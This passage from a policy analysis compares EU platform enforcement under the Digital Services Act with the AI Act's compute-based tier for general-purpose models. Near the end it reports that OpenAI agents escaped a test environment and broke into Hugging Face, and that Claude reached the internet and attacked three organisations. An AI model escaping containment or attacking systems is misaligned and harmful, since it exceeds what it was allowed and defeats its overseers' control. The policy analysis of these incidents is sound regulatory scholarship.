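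This may be because Google Maps is less risky than TikTok, or because Google complies better than X. These explanations are less convincing for YouTube, which recommends videos to children much as TikTok does. The Commission has sent YouTube five published requests for information.

Complaints probably influence which cases the Commission opens. Consumer groups had bought and tested Temu's products before the Commission did, and three national authorities passed on complaints about Meta. Following complaints takes few resources and can find real problems, but it favours harms that organised groups campaign against. Complaints also don't explain the delay over Shein, which consumer groups targeted too. The Commission designated Shein a month before Temu but took almost 22 months to open a case against it.

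The nationality of the companies investigated is relevant to the American accusation that the Act is a weapon against American companies. The Commission has investigated five of the 17 American-owned services whose extra duties have begun (counting Booking.com, which has an American parent) and all four services with Chinese roots: TikTok, AliExpress, Temu and Shein. The two Chinese-owned marketplaces account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines, or 86%.

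These numbers make it difficult to argue that the Commission treats American companies worst, but they don't prove that it is fair. Marketplaces that ship cheap goods directly from distant factories may well sell more dangerous products, which would justify the difference. Alternatively, officials may find it politically easier to fine a Chinese company than an American one.

### Slow and selective, or setting standards?

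The table is almost enough to show that enforcement is slow. A typical proceeding takes about two years to reach any final decision, which often covers only the easiest part of the case. Meta's first commitments came 31 months after its case opened, and they concern only how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has another four months to carry them out. Three years after the first duties took effect, no court had ruled on a fine under the Act.

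The Commission's defenders can argue that the first cases under any law are the slowest. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, treats the X fine as a success that the EU is too timid to claim. The work has also sped up as the enforcement team has grown. The Commission issued one set of preliminary findings in 2024, five in 2025 and eight in 2026, counting those for the pornography sites as one set. Final decisions stayed at three a year in 2025 and 2026, but more should follow in 2027 if the usual delay after preliminary findings holds.

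After the Temu and AliExpress decisions, other marketplaces know that they have to test their own products, include figures in their risk assessments and check whether they have enough moderators. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* identifies risk assessment and transparency as two clear priorities in the record. Fines may rise, because the Commission took the early stage of enforcement into account when it set AliExpress's fine, and it can't do so indefinitely.

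It is less clear that companies behave differently as a result. TikTok Lite and LinkedIn are the best examples of quick change under pressure, and both involved a feature the company could drop without much loss. Meta's scam advertisements, by contrast, brought in revenue, and the risk from them hardly changed over Meta's first four annual reports, at least on the Commission's provisional account.

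So the standard-setting view looks right about cheap changes, but it is still unproven for expensive ones. The addictive-design cases against TikTok and Meta will be a much better test. In its preliminary findings of July 2026, the Commission suggested that Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less geared to engagement. These features keep people looking at the screen, where Meta earns its money by showing them advertisements. By 5 December 2026, the Commission had not made a final decision on addictive design in either case.

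## The AI Act's tier for models with systemic risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, mostly regulates AI by its use, with strict rules for sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies build into chatbots and other products. All providers of these models have some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. The Commission supervises these providers itself, through its AI Office.

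The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it, is greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

### From users to compute

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no systemic-risk tier. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

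The DSA's figure of 45 million users also came up in negotiations over the AI Act. In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed sorting models and systems into groups with different duties. According to press reports at the time, one group was to consist of general-purpose systems with at least 45 million registered end users or 10,000 registered business users in the EU. France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for the underlying models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules but based the upper tier on a model's capabilities, judged mainly by compute. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an undated draft, has almost the same wording as the final law under an older article number.

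Compute has two advantages over user numbers as a threshold for this tier. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can count a model's users until it is on the market. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so its developer may not know how many there are. But compute doesn't measure how many people a model could affect, so the Act keeps user figures as secondary criteria.

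### What the presumption presumes

Under Article 51, a model is in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is also in the tier if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider can try to show that it should not be in the tier.

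Compute is a less direct test than the number of users under the Digital Services Act, where size alone is enough for designation. The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. But a developer can use a lot of compute to train a mediocre model, and a very capable model may be fairly safe.

The definition is also relative to the best models available. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission describes the tier as covering "the most advanced models at that point in time" and others with an equivalent impact. A model could therefore qualify when it is new but no longer have high-impact capabilities two years later, even though its training compute has not changed.

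*Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, calls for the compute threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and for benchmarks to supplement it. The Commission must make these changes by delegated act when they are necessary to reflect the state of the art. It doesn't seem to have used this power yet, since the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is adjusted only for changes in the EU's population.

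### How to count training compute

Providers count their own compute, as platforms count their own users. Under Recital 111, the total includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before its release, such as pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). Under this wording, a safety test of a finished model shouldn't count, because it isn't meant to make the model more capable.

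The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate compute either from the model's design or from the hardware. The first method uses a simple formula for the most common type of language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

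Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The hardware method gives a similar answer. Meta reported about 31 million hours of processor time on chips with a peak speed of roughly 989 trillion operations a second, and it typically achieved about 40% of that speed:

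31 million × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results differ by about 16%, which is within the 30% error that the guidelines allow. Both place the model clearly above the threshold.

The table applies the first method to three models, using figures that their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used for each token, in billions | Training tokens, in trillions | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the threshold |
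|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Using the total in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold.

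Synthetic data can also put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a larger model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens, that took about another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold only because it includes the compute used to generate training data.

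The formula is least useful for models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and receives a score. Generating those attempts takes computation that a count of the pre-training text leaves out. A developer that used only the formula could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The same guidelines use 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for the systemic-risk tier, to help decide whether something is a general-purpose model. The Commission's experts based this figure on eight small models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

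Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute to modify this model than the threshold for the systemic-risk tier without taking on a provider's duties.

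### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the tier or learning that its model will meet it. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before a large pre-training run, so the notification may come months before the model exists. The DSA requires no such advance notice from platform providers, who report past user numbers twice a year.

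Along with its notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, puts the burden of proof on the provider. If its arguments aren't well enough supported, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the tier. The article doesn't suspend the extra duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

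This presumption is close to the one that Amazon wanted for platforms and the General Court rejected. Evidence to rebut it would have to be about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and found it far behind the leading models on every serious benchmark would have a good case, because the model's capabilities would not match those of the most advanced models. The case would be harder to make for a model that is weak at most things but strong at finding security flaws in software.

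Officials would have to examine each such claim, which could be difficult. A provider has an incentive to present tests on which its model does badly, and may not have tried hard to get good results. The Commission would then need its own tests, or outside experts, to check whether the model is as weak as the provider claims.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model with less compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces, sets out what the Commission must consider:

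- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The old business-user threshold is part of the sixth criterion. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes a high impact on the market. The Commission must still weigh all the criteria before deciding whether to put the model in the tier. The number of registered end users counts too, but the Act sets no threshold for it like the DSA's 45 million. How to measure reach is still unsettled. In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study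 of the question, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why the power is useful. Training it took about a third of the compute set as the threshold, but DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. If those results were right, the model arguably had high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, and DeepSeek would have had to notify the Commission if the rule had already applied. But the model would not have been presumed to have those capabilities, so a provider in that position could stay silent and leave the Commission to find the evidence.

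Article 52 lets the provider of a model designated by the Commission request a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. Providers whose models met the test without being designated don't have this right. A model's training compute can't fall, so a model can't leave the tier by dropping below the threshold, as Stripchat left the list of platforms. An ageing model above the threshold could leave if the Commission raised the threshold, or perhaps if the Commission accepted late arguments about the model's capability, but the Act has no clear procedure for considering such arguments.

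Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't seem to have published one as of early December 2026. Without a list like the one for platforms, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has failed to notify the Commission of a model or has persuaded it to leave the model out of the tier.

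### The extra duties

Article 55 gives providers in the upper tier four main duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

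The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety chapter concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Digital Services Act's list for platforms is quite different and focuses on areas such as illegal content, elections and the protection of minors. Both laws use the phrase "systemic risk", but a good assessment under one could omit most of what matters under the other.

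The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent company that refused, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). A provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

The AI Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit like the one for designated platforms, or require providers to publish their risk assessments. The platform audits haven't been a great success, but the AI Office starts with even less independent evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The letter calls for the EU to be able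 to verify providers' claims about compute and test results.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Where the two laws meet

Lawmakers tried to avoid duplicate work for providers whose models or AI systems are embedded in designated very large online platforms or search engines. (An AI system is the working product built around a model, such as a chatbot.) Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that follows the Digital Services Act's rules on assessing and reducing risks is presumed to have met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

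That exception could be large. A search engine's risk assessment might well cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date, but it would be unlikely to cover whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or could itself escape a test environment. OpenAI could perhaps rely on the recital for some risks once ChatGPT's extra duties begin, but it would still need a separate assessment of its models' most dangerous capabilities.

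Designation under the Digital Services Act now also affects who supervises some AI systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are part of a designated platform or search engine, or that constitute one. National authorities still supervise some systems of the first kind, such as those for the police, banks and courts.

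As a result, the threshold of 45 million users now also helps determine who supervises an AI system under the AI Act. If Zalando built a shopping assistant on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the assistant because Zalando is a designated platform. If Zalando then won its appeal and lost its designation, a national authority would take over.

The AI Office's new powers over these systems are much like the Commission's powers over platforms. Officials can inspect and seal business premises, copy records and make a company's commitments binding. They must issue preliminary findings before finding a breach. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Investigations under the Digital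 Services Act have no such deadline.

The two laws could overlap in the case of Grok, which the Commission is already investigating under the Digital Services Act. The omnibus bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The AI Office could therefore examine whether Grok's safeguards were reasonable, while the Commission's platform team examines X's risk reports. Under Recital 32 of the omnibus, the platform's risk assessment and audit are the first place to look, although the AI Office keeps its own power to investigate. Each authority must take into account any final fine the company has already received for the same conduct.

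Under the same recital, officials may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Although both teams work for the Commission, the AI Act team can't use a document that the platform team got from X as evidence unless X consents. There is a fair reason for this, since a company should know what an investigation is about before it hands over its records. But officials may have to ask for the same document twice, and a company gains time by refusing consent.

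### Staff and workload

The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because there is no public list. In December 2024 the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of these may not be on sale in the EU, and developers don't always disclose enough for a reliable estimate. But that count is higher than the 28 services on the Commission's list of platforms, even though it is well over a year old. One developer can have several models in the tier, so the number of companies to supervise is much smaller.

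The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website. The office also promotes AI research and helps businesses adopt the technology, so this figure isn't comparable with the 138 posts for supervising platforms that year. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced for its task. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's target for supervising platforms is 270 posts in 2026.

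The omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Model providers pay no yearly fee like the one that funds platform supervision. The AI Office can charge companies for the cost of dealing with a breach involving an AI system, but this doesn't help it hire staff before it finds a breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that complaints about resources have continued since enforcement began. The omnibus may have made the shortage worse by adding AI systems inside platforms to the AI Office's work. Money alone might not be enough to fix it, since the platform fee hasn't solved the Commission's hiring problem.

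### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. The office can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require changes. In the most serious cases, it can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). That percentage is half the maximum for platforms under the Digital Services Act.

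The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened a channel for anonymous reports from people who work with the providers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Such reports could be valuable because a few companies hold most of the evidence.

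The first serious cases concern events that predate the powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. According to reporting summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

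*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens cases in December, the AI Office will have opened them about four months after its powers began. The platform team took almost the same time to open its first case, against X, after the first platforms' extra duties began.

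Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. The exemption seems to fit well if the models were unreleased. It is a weaker defence for a model that customers could already use, because a provider is still bound by its duties when it tests a product already on sale.

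The argument for the Commission rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, but a court could still prefer the plain words of the exemption. The AI Office could then have little to enforce during the months when a developer uses its most capable model only internally.

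## What the platform regime does and does not teach about the AI tier

In both tiers the Commission relies mainly on one number that companies calculate themselves. Most other features of the two regimes differ.

| | Platforms (Digital Services Act) | AI models (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Average monthly users in the EU | Capabilities, presumed from training compute |
| Threshold | 45 million, tied to the EU's population | 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Commission can change |
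| When the number is known | After people have used the service | Before or during training |
| Who counts | The provider, though the Commission can use other data | The provider |
| Is a Commission decision needed? | Yes | No, if the model meets the test |
| Rebuttal | A provider can dispute only the count and the category | A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
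| Designation below the threshold | No | Yes, on criteria such as test results and reach |
| Exit | After a year below the threshold, plus four months | None based on compute; models the Commission designated can get a reassessment |
| Funding | Yearly fee on designated providers | EU budget |
| Who supervises the rest | National authorities | The AI Office for other general-purpose models, national authorities for most AI systems |
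| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Removal from the market | Only in extreme cases, with a court involved | The AI Office can order it |

The AI Act's fines are lower than the Digital Services Act's, but its last resort is easier to use, because the Digital Services Act sets a very high bar for banning a platform. Peers describes that bar as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content.

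A platform with fewer than 45 million users is supervised by its home country's authority, which is why it was unclear for months who was responsible for Kick. A model below the systemic-risk tier has lighter duties but the same supervisor as one in it, the AI Office. Weak national supervision is more likely to be a problem for AI systems, the products built on the models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for AI supervision.

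### Why the list of platforms stays short

People can use only so many services. Suppose the average EU resident visits 30 platforms and search engines a month. A service needs 10% of the population to qualify, so the number that could qualify is at most:

30 / 0.10 = 300

Even that would require every service to have exactly the minimum audience, but a few services have most of the users. The 28 designated services have more than 3 billion monthly users between them, counting each person once per service, or nearly seven services for each of the EU's 450 million residents. For another 28 services to qualify, even at the minimum size, the average resident would have to start using almost three more. The list of designated services took 40 months to grow from 19 to 28.

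Nothing similar limits the number of models above a fixed amount of compute, because the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing. A simple formula gives the number of years a developer can trail the leader and still cross the threshold:

years behind = ln(largest training run / threshold) / ln(yearly growth)

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for leading models. They put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 4.5 times a year, the largest run would reach about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026:

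ln(4.6 × 10²⁷ / 10²⁵) / ln 4.5 ≈ 4.1 years

That may be too high. In the data they used, the largest model of 2024 was slightly smaller than Gemini Ultra, and their median forecast has only two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the lag is 3.1 years. Either way, the threshold now covers developers at least three years behind the leaders in compute. They may be less far behind in ability, since better methods get more out of the same compute, as DeepSeek-V3 showed.

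### How many models there could be

Kumar and Manning forecast the total compute available for AI and assume that 30–40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divide that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

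| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The same method, applied to 2020 to 2023, produced intervals that contained all the actual counts. However, the forecast dates from April 2025 and isn't a forecast of the AI Office's caseload. Some of the models it counts won't be on sale in the EU, and some may generate only images or video and so not count as general-purpose. But the database also misses some models, and a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can become a provider too.

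The number of developers matters as well as the number of models. A developer can reuse much of its safety work from one model to the next, so 77 models take much less work than 77 platforms would. But each new model can have new abilities that need testing.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to move it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, and notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. On Kumar and Manning's medians, this change would delay the growth in the number of models above the threshold by about two years. They expect 47 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2027, almost the same as the 45 above 10²⁵ at the end of 2025.

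Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the leading model. If the tier covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its distance from the leader. Developers would also find it hard to plan for a moving threshold, because it would depend on training runs that their competitors may keep secret.

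The better option is probably to raise the fixed threshold every year or two and individually designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. Developers would then know the threshold in advance. But the Commission would have to act regularly, and after four years with the power to adopt a method for counting platform users, it still hasn't adopted one.

### What rebuttals cost a regulator

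If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, more developers will have a good argument for exemption. Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 above 10²⁷ and three above 10²⁸. Roughly five in six of the models above the threshold would have used less than a tenth as much compute as the largest. Many of their developers could argue that their models no longer match the most advanced ones. Such arguments could become routine, even though the AI Act allows them only "exceptionally".

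The Digital Markets Act offers the best evidence of how much work this involves. It imposes competition rules on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. In *Bytedance v Commission*, the General Court (2024) sets out how the presumption works. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

- it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three EU countries;
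- the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- it has had that many users in each of the last three years.

The company can submit arguments against the presumption along with its notification. The Commission can reject weak arguments immediately. If the arguments are strong enough, it can open a market investigation.

Ten rebuttals succeeded in just over a year, five of them after an investigation. When the Commission designated the first 22 services in September 2023, it accepted the rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, although all three met the thresholds. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service for five months, then decided not to designate any of them. In 2024 it accepted the rebuttals for TikTok's and X's advertising services without an investigation, and the one for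 X's social network after a five-month investigation.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued against designation, saying among other things that its EU turnover was too low and that its market value came mainly from China. The Commission rejected the arguments and designated it on 5 September. Meeting either the turnover test or the market value test is enough, so failing one did not exempt ByteDance. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022.

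The General Court upheld the decision in July 2024, after a fast-track procedure of about eight months. It held that a company can use non-numerical arguments, but they must relate directly to the presumptions. It also held that the company must do more than raise doubts and must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question.

ByteDance appealed, and at the hearing in May 2026 its lawyer said that 70–80% of TikTok's users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups may still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

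On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi proposed dismissing the appeal in a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that Biondi would keep the General Court's standard and require "genuinely compelling" arguments. The Commission would have to investigate if a company presented such arguments. Schrepel, a critic of the law, objects that this reverses the usual position in competition cases, where the authority has the burden of proof. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in this case. That is limited support for his objection, because the judges were interpreting a new law with its own wording.

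On this evidence, the Commission can handle about ten rebuttals a year. The evidence also weakens the General Court's argument that assessing other criteria would take too long, which was one of its reasons for rejecting Amazon's proposal of a rebuttable presumption for platforms. However, the work doesn't end with the decision. Apple sued over iMessage even though the Commission had left it off the list, and the court dismissed that part of its case as inadmissible in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

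AI rebuttals will probably be harder to assess, because estimates of a model's abilities depend on how well somebody tests for them, whereas the number of businesses that use Outlook.com is a matter of record. A five-month investigation is also long for a product that its developer may replace within the year. The AI Act is better designed in one respect, because a developer's duties continue while the Commission assesses its rebuttal, which should discourage weak claims. Under the Digital Markets Act, a service has no gatekeeper duties while the Commission investigates its rebuttal, so a company gains from delay.

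It isn't clear that the AI Act sets the same standard of proof as the Digital Markets Act. Both laws ask for "sufficiently substantiated" arguments and use the word "exceptionally", but only the Digital Markets Act also requires the arguments to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider could therefore argue that the AI Act's standard is lower. The AI Office could reply that the AI Act has no separate investigation stage, so a provider has to prove its whole case, not just justify a closer look. The second reading seems more natural, because Article 52 requires the provider to demonstrate that its model poses no systemic risk.

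There is also a dispute about what a developer may try to prove. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities alone don't put a model in the tier; it must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. A very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might then be exempt. This is a plausible reading of the text, but it would free the developer from the tier's duty to maintain the safeguards that had earned the exemption. Zalando made a similar argument about its careful choice of sellers, and the judges answered that Zalando could change that policy at any time.

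### Which court rulings would carry over

The Amazon ruling is the most useful ruling for defending the AI Act's compute threshold. EU courts let lawmakers use a simple number unless it is manifestly inappropriate, and a developer challenging the threshold would face the same test. The AI Act should be easier to defend than the DSA because it lets developers rebut the presumption that the threshold creates, an option platforms don't have.

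A developer's best answer would be that compute differs from reach, because a large training run doesn't by itself expose anyone to harm, while a service used by a tenth of the population can expose many people to any harm it causes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, and a less direct one than a model's capabilities. The developer could add that the threshold is out of date. The AI Act requires the Commission to change it when the state of the art makes this necessary. In 2028 a company could accept that lawmakers chose a reasonable threshold in 2024 and still argue that the Commission broke the law by not updating it. Judges might be less lenient about that than about the original choice, because they would be reviewing whether the Commission had followed lawmakers' instructions.

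The Zalando ruling carries over less well to the AI tier. It lets the Commission count a platform's whole audience if the company can't separate the users who should be counted from those who shouldn't. Suppose a developer has used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one cluster and says that 40% of it went into another model that it abandoned. The remaining model would be at 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. If the developer had no records of the split, the AI Office might try to count all of the compute toward the remaining model.

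But Zalando's web pages made it likely that most visitors had seen outside merchants' goods, whereas a shared group of computers doesn't make it likely that all the work went into one model. The AI Office would also be using a presumption about compute to support a presumption about capability. A court might find that too much, although it would have little sympathy for a developer with such poor records.

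Meta and TikTok won their fee cases because the Commission had put an essential counting method in the wrong kind of legal act, when the fee provision required a delegated act. An AI developer just over the compute threshold would probably fail if it tried the same argument. The method for estimating training compute is in Commission guidelines, which are not a delegated act either, but the AI Act doesn't require a delegated act for deciding which models are in the tier. Zalando is the closer precedent, and in that case the lack of an official method didn't matter. The fee judgments would become much more relevant if lawmakers introduced a supervisory fee for AI developers.

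All of these rulings are under appeal, so the Court of Justice could still change what they mean for AI.

The Stripchat ruling depended on data from an outside firm that estimates web traffic. The AI Office has no equally good outside source of data on training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. Outside researchers can estimate compute only if they know something about the model's size, data or hardware.

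The same work warns of ways to get around a threshold, such as splitting training across reporting boundaries or distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The EU has already partly closed some of these routes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that fine-tuning likely counts towards the EU threshold, whereas a 2023 US order on AI left this unclear. Compute used to generate synthetic data also counts. But Recital 111 doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model, even though that training makes its answers useful to the smaller one.

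The AI Act's compute threshold counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained mostly with integer arithmetic could stay below it. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore advise the EU to count operations of any kind.

The AI Office has some advantages over the team that investigated Telegram. It can demand records from the developer without relying on a national authority. Large training runs also leave traces that are hard to hide, including electricity use and payments for chips or cloud services. Those traces would be enough to show that a run reported as 10²⁴ FLOP was really 10²⁶, but probably not to settle whether the true number was 0.9 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁵.

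### What the enforcement record suggests

The Commission should be able to identify what to supervise much sooner under the AI tier. ChatGPT search had about 15 months before its extra duties began, whereas a model developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training begins.

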